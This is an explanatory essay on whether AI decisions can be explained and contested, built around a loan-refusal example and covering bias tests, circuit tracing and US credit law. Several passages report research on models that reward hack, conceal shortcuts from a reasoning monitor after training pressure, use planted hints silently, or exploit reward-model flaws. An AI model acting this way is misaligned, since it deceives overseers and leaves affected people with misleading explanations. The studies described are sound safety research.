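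Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an insurmountable concern in the refusal and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It never cited religion. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

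The refused applicant in that pair would have received a letter about her debts, with correct figures and a reasonable argument. She could not have learned from it that a different sentence in her application might have got her the loan. The pair alone does not prove that religion decided her case, because the model responded only once to each version and its responses can vary by chance. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of applications, and no applicant could submit that many.

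Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. The influences they found included the formality of the writing and fluency in Spanish, and an employer might have a good reason to consider Spanish fluency. The models also often cited the facts that influenced them. In 83% of the cases where the search did not report an unverbalised bias for a particular model and fact, the reason was that the model had cited the fact.

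### Penalising a model for what it writes

A lender that found improper reasons in its model's output might train the model to stop giving them. Google has published evidence that a model trained this way can stop stating the reasons but continue the behaviour. Google studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

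*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for the model. The evidence is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures from it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking less.

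The 61% refers to vocabulary, not shortcuts, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run. In a similar run that Google used for comparison, where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. These are only two small runs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

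Models can also learn to use a hint without mentioning it, even when nobody penalises them for mentioning it. When Yanda Chen and others rewarded models in a way that led them to rely on planted hints, the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A lender could create either problem accidentally. If it rewarded its model for writing refusal letters that lawyers approved, a letter that never mentioned religion would earn approval whether or not religion had influenced the decision.

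### When written reasoning is informative

Written reasoning still has value, and the best argument for it concerns tasks that a model cannot do without writing. A model does only a limited amount of computation before each word, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes them part of the process that produces the answer. Scott Emmons and others argued in 2025 that this makes the reasoning useful for monitoring a model's behaviour on sufficiently complex tasks. Arcuschin and colleagues accept the point but add that the reasoning can be necessary but incomplete. A model might need to write out a sum and still be influenced by something it never wrote down.

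Researchers can test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, as Tamera Lanham and others did with Claude models in 2023. If the answer stays the same despite these changes, the reasoning was probably not producing it. The dependence varied a good deal between tasks, so a test on mathematics problems is weak evidence about loan letters.

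To work out whether a loan applicant can afford the repayments, the model may have to add up a year of bank statements, and it probably needs to write the totals down. The applicant could then see any error in them and point it out. But the model does not need to write anything down to weigh the result against two missed payments, because it could answer yes or no at once. The argument from necessity is therefore weakest for the judgement she is most likely to dispute.

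Reasoning can also be useful to an examiner without being fully faithful. Bowen Baker and others argued in 2025 that a monitor only needs the text to be a good indicator of the behaviour it is looking for. If a model's reasoning mentions religion in only 12% of the affected cases, an auditor who reads several hundred of them will come across it, but an applicant who has only her own letter to read may not.

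### Tracing a decision inside the model

Stated reasons would be easier to assess if researchers could compare them with what the model computed, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Their first obstacle is that single neurons, the basic units of a network, tend to respond to several unrelated things. A network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

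Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the addition example in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using a much larger set of components called features. Training rewards accurate copying and penalises having many features active at once, so only around a hundred are active at each word. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is active and looking for what they have in common.

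For a particular prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the later ones:

effect of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The effects on a feature add up to its total input, much as an income of 4 and a weight of 5 contribute 20 points to the loan score. The effects can simply be added because the researchers hold the model's nonlinear parts fixed, including its attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it takes information from. They draw the results as an attribution graph, with features as points and effects as lines, and delete the points that contribute little to the output.

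The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost features in the original. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph includes a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state was a real step in the computation. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account was correct but incomplete.

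Researchers can use the same method to check a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and told it that a person had worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote an apparent calculation that gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4, dividing by 5 because the next step was to multiply by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning ended at those instead. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, the model reached 8 whatever they suggested, and the graph showed that it had actually calculated the root. It would have been hard to tell from the written reasoning alone which calculation was real. However, the researchers had a clear idea of what they were looking for, and an auditor often won't have one.

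### How much of the behaviour a trace covers

These traces are incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues ran their copy of a small 18-layer model on its own, using a varied set of prompts that excluded those that were easy for the original. The copy's most likely next word matched the original's on about 50% of them. For an individual graph, they correct the copy's errors so that its output matches exactly, but the corrections appear in the graph as points that nobody can interpret. Deleting the minor points makes a graph about ten times smaller, but it then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of lines.

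Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs hold the attention patterns fixed, so they also leave out why the model attended to one word and not another. In the cosine example, they show how the model used the suggested answer but not why it attended to it. Similarly, a graph could show a refused applicant how the model used a remark in her letter without showing why it attended to that remark.

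The labels are another weak point, because they depend on which text researchers examine. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The trained model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional study. One feature was active almost exclusively on passages about that study or the flaws, so a researcher who looked only at ordinary documents would have labelled it as a narrow topic. But although the feature was active in only one of 100 short questions and statements, it was active in all 100 when the researchers formatted them as conversations with an assistant. The model was representing the flaws whenever it acted as an assistant, and suppressing this and related features made it exploit the flaws less.

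Similarly, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of a journal called *Polymer*, where the model had to work out the publication year from a volume number. A label such as "missed payments" in a loan model would also need to be checked against text other than credit files. The feature might respond just as strongly to missed appointments, and a lender that had looked only at credit files would have no reason to suspect it.

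### Who can use such explanations

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that mechanistic interpretability can give an account of how a whole system works. LIME and counterfactuals explain one decision at a time, and no collection of their explanations adds up to such an account. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into working parts, finding out what each part does and testing the results with interventions. They argue that someone who knows a system's functional organisation can predict how it will behave in untested situations.

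Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could have highlighted the label, but it could not have explained why the writing counted for more than the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict. Kästner and Crook note that an airport weapons scanner could have the same weakness.

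The example supports their claim about prediction, though it concerns only one striking fault. They acknowledge that the approach takes more time and labour than the alternatives. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers in the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say the approach still has "considerable distance" to cover before it meets most of its goals. They expect difficulty partly because models often solve problems in ways that people would not. Some image models recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it, and a small network trained on clock-like arithmetic used Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves. A faithful account of such a model may be no easier to follow than the model's behaviour.

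Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that interpretability research has yet done much for anyone outside the field. Its tools require detailed knowledge of how networks are built, and most require access to the model's parameters, which the companies with the most powerful models rarely give. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks. When researchers have compared methods for steering a model's behaviour, ordinary prompting and further training have often worked better than methods based on interpretability. Learning that two layers of a network interact does not help a radiologist, who, as Orgad and colleagues put it, needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, or a policymaker, who needs a summary of how fair the system is or whether it complies with the rules.

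They still believe the work can be useful, and some of their examples involve people who don't build models. One project extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity during a safety audit. But most of the successes they list are developers' tasks, such as correcting a fact that a model has learned or finding mislabelled training examples.

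The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Kästner and Crook mainly want systems to be safe. Passengers benefit if an engineer finds the fault in an airport scanner, even if nobody explains it to them. A refused applicant also gains indirectly if the lender uses a trace to fix its model, but she cannot use the trace to contest her own refusal unless someone translates it. Language models can rewrite technical explanations for lay readers, but this extra step can introduce errors. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal with it, which fits the needs of an engineer better than those of a person who wants to know whether she was treated properly.

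### Training models to describe themselves

If models explain themselves badly because they learned from human explanations, developers could instead train them on accurate descriptions of their own workings. It is hard to know which descriptions are accurate, but three projects from 2025 solved this problem in different ways.

Dillon Plunkett and others trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between options such as flats, holidays and loans according to randomly generated weights, for example how much natural light matters in a flat compared with quiet. The training examples showed only choices, never the weights. Because the researchers had set the weights, they could check the models' explanations against them. When asked how much each attribute counted, the models gave answers that matched the weights fairly well. Further training on correct answers improved the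 match, and the improvement carried over to decisions for which the researchers had not set the weights. This is close to what a loan applicant would want from a functional explanation, although the models were weighing a short list of attributes rather than reading a letter.

Belinda Li and others trained models to describe what their features represent, how changes to their internal activity would affect the output, and which words in the input mattered. They used interpretability tools to produce the correct answers for training. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model usually described itself better than a different model could describe it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that the explanations draw on the model's access to its own workings. But a model trained this way also learns the tools'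 mistakes. If researchers mislabel a feature because they examined too narrow a set of texts, the model will learn the wrong label.

Miles Turpin and others trained a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt had influenced it, then trained it further with rewards for following cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a cue without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The model still followed the cues but was much more open about it, the reverse of what happened in Google's run. If a lender's model had learned to admit such influences, its refusal letters might mention religion, and the lender would then have to decide what to do about those refusals.

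## Why an accurate explanation may not justify the decision

Suppose the lender solves every problem described so far. It goes back to the loan formula and shows that the weights came from accurate records. The refused applicant learns that two years at her address earned her 4 points and that ten years would have earned her 20. She still thinks the lender should not count how long she has lived there. The explanation is complete and faithful, but it gives her no reason to change her mind.

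### Rules nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, attribute this kind of disappointment to confusing two properties of models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for a person to grasp. To grasp a model, a person must at least be able to work out what it would do with a given input. This is easier if the output changes at a steady rate, always moves in the same direction, makes no sudden jumps and depends on few inputs. The loan score meets all four conditions.

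A model is nonintuitive if people can see which pattern it relies on but cannot give a sensible explanation of why the pattern exists. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to each person based on the fruit that person eats for breakfast. Anyone could apply that rule without anybody being able to say why it works.

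Existing laws and technical methods, they argue, deal almost entirely with inscrutability. Their case against relying on such methods to justify decisions has five steps:

1. Making a model understandable reveals what its rules are, but not why they are the rules or whether they are good ones.
2. People usually get from the description to a verdict by intuition, often without noticing.
3. Intuition can pick out patterns that are obviously right or wrong, but it is a poor guide to patterns that are merely strange.
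4. Much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns that people would not have thought of.
5. To judge such a model, people therefore need to know why its rules are what they are, which means looking at how its developers made it.

Where Zednik answers the "why" question with a regularity in the world, Selbst and Barocas look for the answer in the developers' choices.

### Where intuition works and where it fails

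In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone with a little medical knowledge could intuitively see that something was wrong. The pattern in the records was real, but it existed because asthma patients monitor their breathing, come to hospital sooner and get faster, more focused treatment.

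Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had relied on skin cancer instead. Doctors would have been unable to explain the pattern, but they would also have had no good grounds for dismissing it. They could not have settled the matter by inspecting the model.

A convincing story is weak evidence, because the opposite story can be just as convincing. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photographs, but they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up.

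People who rely on intuition to judge a model need a policy for patterns that make no intuitive sense. For example, one company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in the job. Its chief analytics officer suggested that such people make active, informed choices, which may be true or may be a story invented to fit the result. Technical researchers tend to keep a strange pattern unless it is clearly an error, while some legal scholars would discard it unless someone can explain it, at least where it disadvantages a protected group. Selbst and Barocas object that both policies settle such cases by default, without finding out more about them. They add that demanding causes instead of correlations would not solve the problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

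### The case of the address rule

The address rule is easy to understand and sounds sensible, but this does little to support it, because the opposite rule would have sounded sensible too. The lender can say that people who stay put have steadier jobs and repay their debts. If the records had shown the opposite, it could have said that people who move are pursuing better-paid work, while those who stay may be stuck in places with few jobs. The rule also has a large effect, since someone who moves after ten years at one address loses 20 points, as many as for missing two payments.

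Selbst and Barocas would ask what the lender was trying to achieve, what limited its options, and what it does with the scores. A lender that wants few defaults will train its model to predict a different outcome than a lender that wants high profits. The lender may have used time at an address only because applicants already gave it on the application form, while checking how long they had held their jobs would have cost money.

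Suppose the developers also fitted a formula without the address and found that it let through three more defaulters per thousand loans. The applicant and the lender can then argue about whether avoiding those defaults is worth penalising everyone who moves. If the developers never tried a formula without the address, the lender cannot claim that it needed the rule.

Some objections concern how people use a model's predictions rather than the model itself. A lender could use an accurate prediction of default to find people with few other options and charge them more than their risk warrants. Selbst and Barocas point out that anyone can recognise this as predatory without examining the model.

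However, careful development doesn't guarantee a fair rule, and careless developers can arrive at one by luck. Selbst and Barocas claim only that evidence of care can sometimes justify a model. They want reviewers to compare the developers' reasons with society's priorities, as expressed in law and policy. That comparison takes judgement, and probably some intuition, but it is easier to argue usefully about the cost of three defaults than about whether an address "makes sense".

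### Asking "why" at five stages

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives a more detailed account of where to look. She uses the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm recommends rejecting, divides the process behind the recommendation into five stages, and asks "why" at each. The table applies the same questions to the loan.

| Stage | Question about Nora | Question about the loan applicant |
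|---|---|---|
| Training data | Would other records, or another standard of success, have changed the result? | Would she have passed if the records had come from better economic times? |
| Learning process | What if the algorithm had learned in another way? | Would a method other than logistic regression have given her address less weight? |
| The model's way of reasoning | How did choices such as the loss function affect the prediction? | What kind of error did the developers train the model to avoid? |
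| Representation of the person | Why do these measured features stand for Nora? | Why does the lender describe her with three numbers, none of which records a stay in hospital? |
| Features and outcome | Which of her features did the prediction depend on? | How many points did each fact add or take away? |

According to Kasirzadeh, most technical work deals with how the model reasons or how features are linked to the outcome. Kasirzadeh also wants design explanations, which explain an outcome by the choices and mathematical facts that shaped the system.

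The developers' choice of which error to minimise can substantially change a model's predictions. In the earlier example of ten past borrowers with short tenancies, four defaulted, and a model trained to minimise squared error predicted a 40% risk. If the developers had minimised absolute error instead, the best single prediction for the same ten would have been 0%. Predicting a risk of *c* gives a total absolute error of 4(1 − c) + 6c = 4 + 2c, which is smallest when *c* is zero. A list of the applicant's features would not reveal that her predicted risk depended on this choice.

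Here the design explanation is also part of a justification. Squared error is the better choice for a lender that wants to know what share of people default, because it is smallest when the prediction equals that share. But this does not show that a 40% risk is a good reason to refuse someone.

The same gap appears in Kasirzadeh's insurance example. The law of large numbers explains why insurers can base prices on a group's past claims, and why a larger group makes an insurer less likely to fail. A careful driver can accept the mathematics and still ask why she should pay for other people's accidents. Kasirzadeh recognises that explanations need to address social and ethical values as well as facts about design.

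### Reasons that people can answer

In a 2022 defence of a right to explanation, Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people the missing reasons. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Vredenburgh bases the right on informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after one's own interests when others make the decisions. People need to know the rules to plan around them, and to challenge the rules they also need to know why the decision-maker thinks its reasons are appropriate.

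One of Vredenburgh's cases concerns Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. An algorithm used his personality test results, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. An accurate counterfactual explanation would be that he would have got an interview with better results. Without this explanation, he could not show that the tests were the reason he didn't get the job. But he would also have to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that it had not affected his performance. An applicant without such reports could receive the same explanation and have no case. If the employers had to explain why they thought the tests mattered for these jobs, both applicants could try to rebut their reasons.

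The philosophers Grote and Paulo object that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use explanations of algorithms. This is a serious problem for a list of Shapley values, but less so for a reason such as "people who have recently moved default more often". Vredenburgh also allows for experts to help people interpret the explanations they receive.

An applicant may also need to know whom to challenge. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* therefore adds institutional explanations, which identify who approved a judgement and who supervises it, and actionable explanations, which set out how people can correct an outcome or have it reviewed. For example, a complaint about the loan cut-off should go to the manager who chose it, not the developers.

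### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

If the explanation exposed a plain mistake, the applicant would not need to win an argument about the lender's reasons. Many researchers hope that people can find such mistakes by comparing explanations with what they know about the world. Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König test mathematically whether this works in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

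They judge decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. A refusal is wrong about the person if she would in fact have repaid. It is wrong about the evidence if her recorded facts warranted approval under the rule

approve if P(repays | recorded facts) > τ

where τ is the lender's cut-off. The lender doesn't know the true probability and has to rely on its model's estimate.

The paper then combines explanations with common-sense rules, which it assumes are correct. For example, a counterfactual may conflict with the rule that similar people should get the same decision. The theorem is that such a conflict proves that a decision somewhere near the applicant is wrong, but not that hers is. The proof is that if two people should get the same decision but get different ones, one of the decisions must be a mistake, and the explanation doesn't identify which.

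A made-up model shows how the mistake can lie elsewhere. Suppose the cut-off is 50% and the model doubles everyone's true chance of repaying up to that point. Someone with a 20% chance gets an estimate of 40% and a refusal, while someone with a 26% chance gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The model has treated similar people differently, but its mistake was to approve the second person. (The paper puts this person at 25%, which falls exactly on the cut-off, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.)

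LIME supports even weaker conclusions. If it gives a negative weight to a feature that should only help, and its simple formula fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's estimates for similar cases must be wrong. But all the estimates for those cases may still fall on the right side of the cut-off, in which case every one of those decisions is correct.

The third method, Anchors, finds conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision in similar cases. Freiesleben, Meding and König compare these conditions with rules about sufficient reasons, such as "anyone with high savings and no missed payments should get a loan". Their theorem holds, but the counterexample meant to show its limits concerns a person whom the rule does not cover. If a correct rule of this kind covers the applicant, refusing her was wrong. But she can work that out from the rule, her own facts and the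 refusal, so the explanation adds nothing. The paper's main conclusion still holds despite the error.

The common-sense rules may be false too. Even a perfect model with a 50% cut-off would refuse someone at 49.9% and approve someone at 50.1%, so the rule about similar people fails wherever there is a cut-off. The paper gives an example from the German loan data in which a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. The mistake might have been approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. The example is also weak evidence about real lenders, because the researchers let this model overfit its data. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

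### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König think that other evidence can show whether a decision was justified, which these explanations cannot do. The simplest example is proof that the lender used incorrect facts. If both of the applicant's missed payments are clerical errors, the lender should have approved her under its own formula.

She might also have evidence that the formula ignores, such as a hospital letter that explains the missed payments. The paper supports using such evidence with a theorem that considering more information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if a lender predicts as well as its information allows. The theorem as stated is true for a cut-off of 50% but can fail for other cut-offs.

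Suppose a lender approves only people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. It has 200 applicants, 85% of whom would repay, so it approves them all and is wrong about 30. The lender then uses new evidence to divide them into two groups of 100, with repayment rates of 75% and 95%. It refuses the first group and approves the second, so it is now wrong about 80 people, including 75 it refused who would have repaid and five it approved who default.

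Weighting the errors repairs the theorem. An 80% cut-off makes sense for a lender that considers a default four times as bad as turning away a good customer. By that measure, its losses fall from 120 to 95. But 75 good borrowers have lost their loans, so whether the extra evidence improved the decisions depends on whether the borrowers' losses count too.

The lender also has to judge how much a hospital stay changes the risk. Selbst and Barocas quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people who overrule a formula because they have extra information are wrong more often than not. A hospital letter is a good reason to look at the case again, but the lender should check whether its exceptions turn out well.

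The last kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. This bound is correct, but it applies to the lender's procedure before anyone knows which model it picked. If refusal is correct, all 70 models that refuse her are right, including the one the lender used. The disagreement shows that chance may have decided her case, which is a stronger reason to review the decision than to reverse it.

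An applicant can use all three kinds of evidence to hold the lender to its own standards. Freiesleben, Meding and König deliberately set aside ethical objections to those standards, so their framework cannot help an applicant whose facts are correct but who thinks lenders should not penalise people for moving.

### Explaining machines as people explain each other

People often accept partial explanations of one another's decisions. When a judge passes a light sentence, it is usually enough to hear that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate them, without an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that explanations of machines can often work the same way. To assess whether a decision is justified, people often need only an explanation that resembles a belief and a desire and tracks how the system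 behaves. The explanation need not be complete or describe the actual computation.

Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. The third is by far the easiest for a chess computer, because one can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli also classes both humans and deep neural networks as systems whose workings are too complex to follow step by step.

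An explanation of this kind might tell the loan applicant that the system aims to avoid defaults and treats recent movers as riskier. She could then offer evidence that recent movers are not riskier, or argue that the aim is wrong. Both would be harder if she were given a thousand model weights instead. Zerilli also requires the explanation to track the model's behaviour, which rules out some misleading explanations. For example, a letter that attributes the refusal to the applicant's debts does not meet this requirement if the model approves people with the same debts when they mention a different religion.

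But explaining a decision in terms of beliefs does not give the grounds for those beliefs. If someone asks the judge why the offender seemed remorseful, the judge can describe the apology in court. If someone asks why recent movers are riskier, the lender has to turn to its records and its developers' choices, which is where Selbst and Barocas wanted to look. Ohm's shoe marketers could say that their system wants to sell shoes and believes that people who eat pears prefer boots, but their customers still wouldn't know why pear eaters would prefer boots.

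Zerilli therefore rebuts the demand to see the whole computation. The argument is most convincing when people already know how to assess the relevant belief, such as one about remorse or missed payments. Zerilli accepts that some cases need deeper explanations.

### The charge of a double standard

According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, several critics of a right to explanation, including Taylor, Karlan and Kugelberg, argue that it demands more transparency of algorithms than people expect of service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice. Under such a right, a bank might keep relying on its loan officers' hunches, which nobody asks it to explain, even if a formula would make fewer mistakes.

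This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of how a model works, since no loan officer could give such an account of their own thinking. It is a weaker argument against requiring reasons. Judges write opinions and officials respond to public comments, so in those settings a machine that gave no reasons would be held to a lower standard than the person it replaced. And if loan officers can currently refuse people on a hunch, we could make the standard consistent by requiring more of them instead of less of the machine.

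A bad rule does more harm in a formula than in one person's judgement, so it deserves closer scrutiny. One loan officer may distrust people who move, but the applicant might get a colleague who does not, whereas a formula penalises every mover. People can also consider evidence that nobody planned for. Freiesleben, Meding and König give the example of a student accused of cheating, who can show her professor handwritten notes and early drafts that a cheating detector with a fixed set of inputs cannot consider.

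The charge is therefore strongest where a person would not have had to give reasons either, as in choosing which advertisement to show, and weakest where the machine replaces someone who had to give reasons or listen to the other side.

### When a good record is enough

A different reply is that a model with a proven record needs no explanation. Developers normally establish reliability by testing a model on cases it has not seen, and the test works whether or not anyone understands the model. The philosopher Duede concludes that a model's opacity makes no difference to this evidence. The public could then rely on experts to check models, much as it relies on scientists. Developers and decision-makers would have to prove that the models work.

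The reply is persuasive for a tool that classifies tumours. Later tests can show whether the tool was right, and the patient and the hospital both want the correct answer. If it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do on patients like those it will be used on, a patient has good reason to want it used even if nobody can explain its results. Replacing it with a tool that is easier to understand but less accurate could lead to more deaths.

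Even in medicine, the record has to cover what the decision depends on. The pneumonia model was correct that past patients with asthma were low-risk, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that made them so. Developers may also have to predict something they can measure instead of what matters. Health costs, for example, are a poor measure of health needs, so a model could predict costs very accurately and still overlook sick people who receive little care.

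Loan decisions are harder to check because the lender sees which approved borrowers default but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its interests also differ from theirs, as with the 75 good borrowers in the earlier example. A good record can show that using the address improves predictions, but not that the improvement justifies the harm to people who move.

High accuracy may not be enough to justify an accusation, even by the decision-maker's own standards. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and a detector flags all of them along with 1% of the honest students. It classifies 99% of the students correctly, yet about 10 of the 30 it flags are innocent. That record might justify using the detector to choose whose work to examine, but not whom to punish.

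Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen argued in 2023 against making explainability a general legal or moral requirement. They object mainly to post-hoc explanations, which may not give the actual reasons for a decision. They think a law requiring such explanations would give people only the appearance of reasons. This is a good argument against requiring a list of important features with every output, and for tools like the tumour classifier it may be better to demand evidence of accuracy. But the lender still has to defend its address rule, because it can do so without any post-hoc method.

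Public bodies are the least able to justify a decision by its accuracy alone. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* cites Reuben Binns's principle that institutions should justify their rules by common principles, not by controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. A benefits office might find that what people eat for breakfast predicts fraud, and tests might confirm it. Someone whose payment was stopped because of their breakfast could accept the test results and still reasonably reject breakfast as a reason for stopping it.

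## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

American and European law both require a lender that refuses someone credit to give her some explanation. The refused loan applicant had three questions: what the model responded to, where that response came from, and whether it was a good reason to refuse her. American law requires the lender to answer part of the first question. European law requires a fuller answer to it, and scholars dispute whether it also requires an answer to the third. Neither clearly requires the lender to tell her about the model's training data.

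### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. It also requires them to give specific reasons when they turn down an applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons, and a lender cannot merely say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. Selbst and Barocas note that most lenders take their reasons from an official sample form, because proper use of the form counts as compliance. The form lists 23 reasons, such as "no credit file" and "length of residence", and has a space for others.

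The loan applicant's notice would probably list late payments to other creditors and length of residence. Both reasons are accurate, since both factors are in the formula and lowered her score compared with the average applicant's. But the lender does not have to tell her how many points each factor was worth, or that she fell 16 points short.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires a creditor's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The creditor must disclose the true factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

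Congress had hoped applicants would be told more. According to a 1976 Senate report quoted by Selbst and Barocas, applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient". One of the report's examples of useful information was that the applicant had lived in the area for only a short time.

### What "length of residence" can leave out

Soon after the Act passed, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real scoring system in which that lesson would have been wrong. According to Selbst and Barocas, applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those with six months to one year and five months received 30, and those with one and a half years to three years and five months received 27. Scores did not return to 39 before seven and a half years.

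Suppose this lender refuses someone who has lived at her address for two years and is 12 points short. Her notice correctly gives "length of residence" as a reason, and she draws the obvious but mistaken conclusion that she should stay where she is. She will need another five and a half years there to earn the 12 points, but she would already have them if she had moved last month.

The notice also omits the rule's oddest feature, that it treats someone who has just moved as a better risk than someone who moved two years ago. The lender may have had a good explanation for this, or the pattern may have been an accident of its records, but the notice requirement doesn't oblige the lender to find out.

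Simpler systems can cause difficulty too. Taylor imagined one that adds up points for eight factors and refuses an applicant who is one point short. A slightly better result on any of the eight would have changed the decision, so all eight could count as principal reasons. But according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, so a lender who follows this advice has to choose among eight equally valid reasons.

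Selbst and Barocas acknowledged in 2018 that modern credit models seemed less complex than the one Taylor described, probably because of these laws. That is less reassuring now that federal examiners have found car lenders using models with more than a thousand variables, because four short phrases cannot convey how such a model treats an applicant.

### The circular on complex algorithms

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB, which had taken over Regulation B in 2011, took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals. Under the circular, a lender could not excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying it did not understand its own model.

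The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed a clear official statement of how the law applies to machine learning, but the Act and Regulation B, which the circular interpreted, still require specific reasons. A lender that lists the wrong factors because its explanation method is unreliable still breaks the rule. Lenders may now have more room to argue about how accurate an approximate method must be, since neither the Act nor the regulation sets a numerical threshold.

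### Explanations after the effects test

The CFPB has since changed what applicants can do with an explanation. For decades, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, also called the effects test, which lets a plaintiff challenge a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in force since 21 July 2026, provides that the Act does not authorise such claims. Its other changes concern credit programmes for disadvantaged groups and lenders who discourage applications, so the duty to give reasons is unchanged.

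Suppose people from one ethnic group move house more often than others, so the loan formula refuses more of them. Under the effects test, the lender would have had to show a legitimate business reason for counting years at an address. The lender could still have lost if an equally effective rule did less harm. To settle that, a court would have wanted to compare the formula with a version that left out years at an address.

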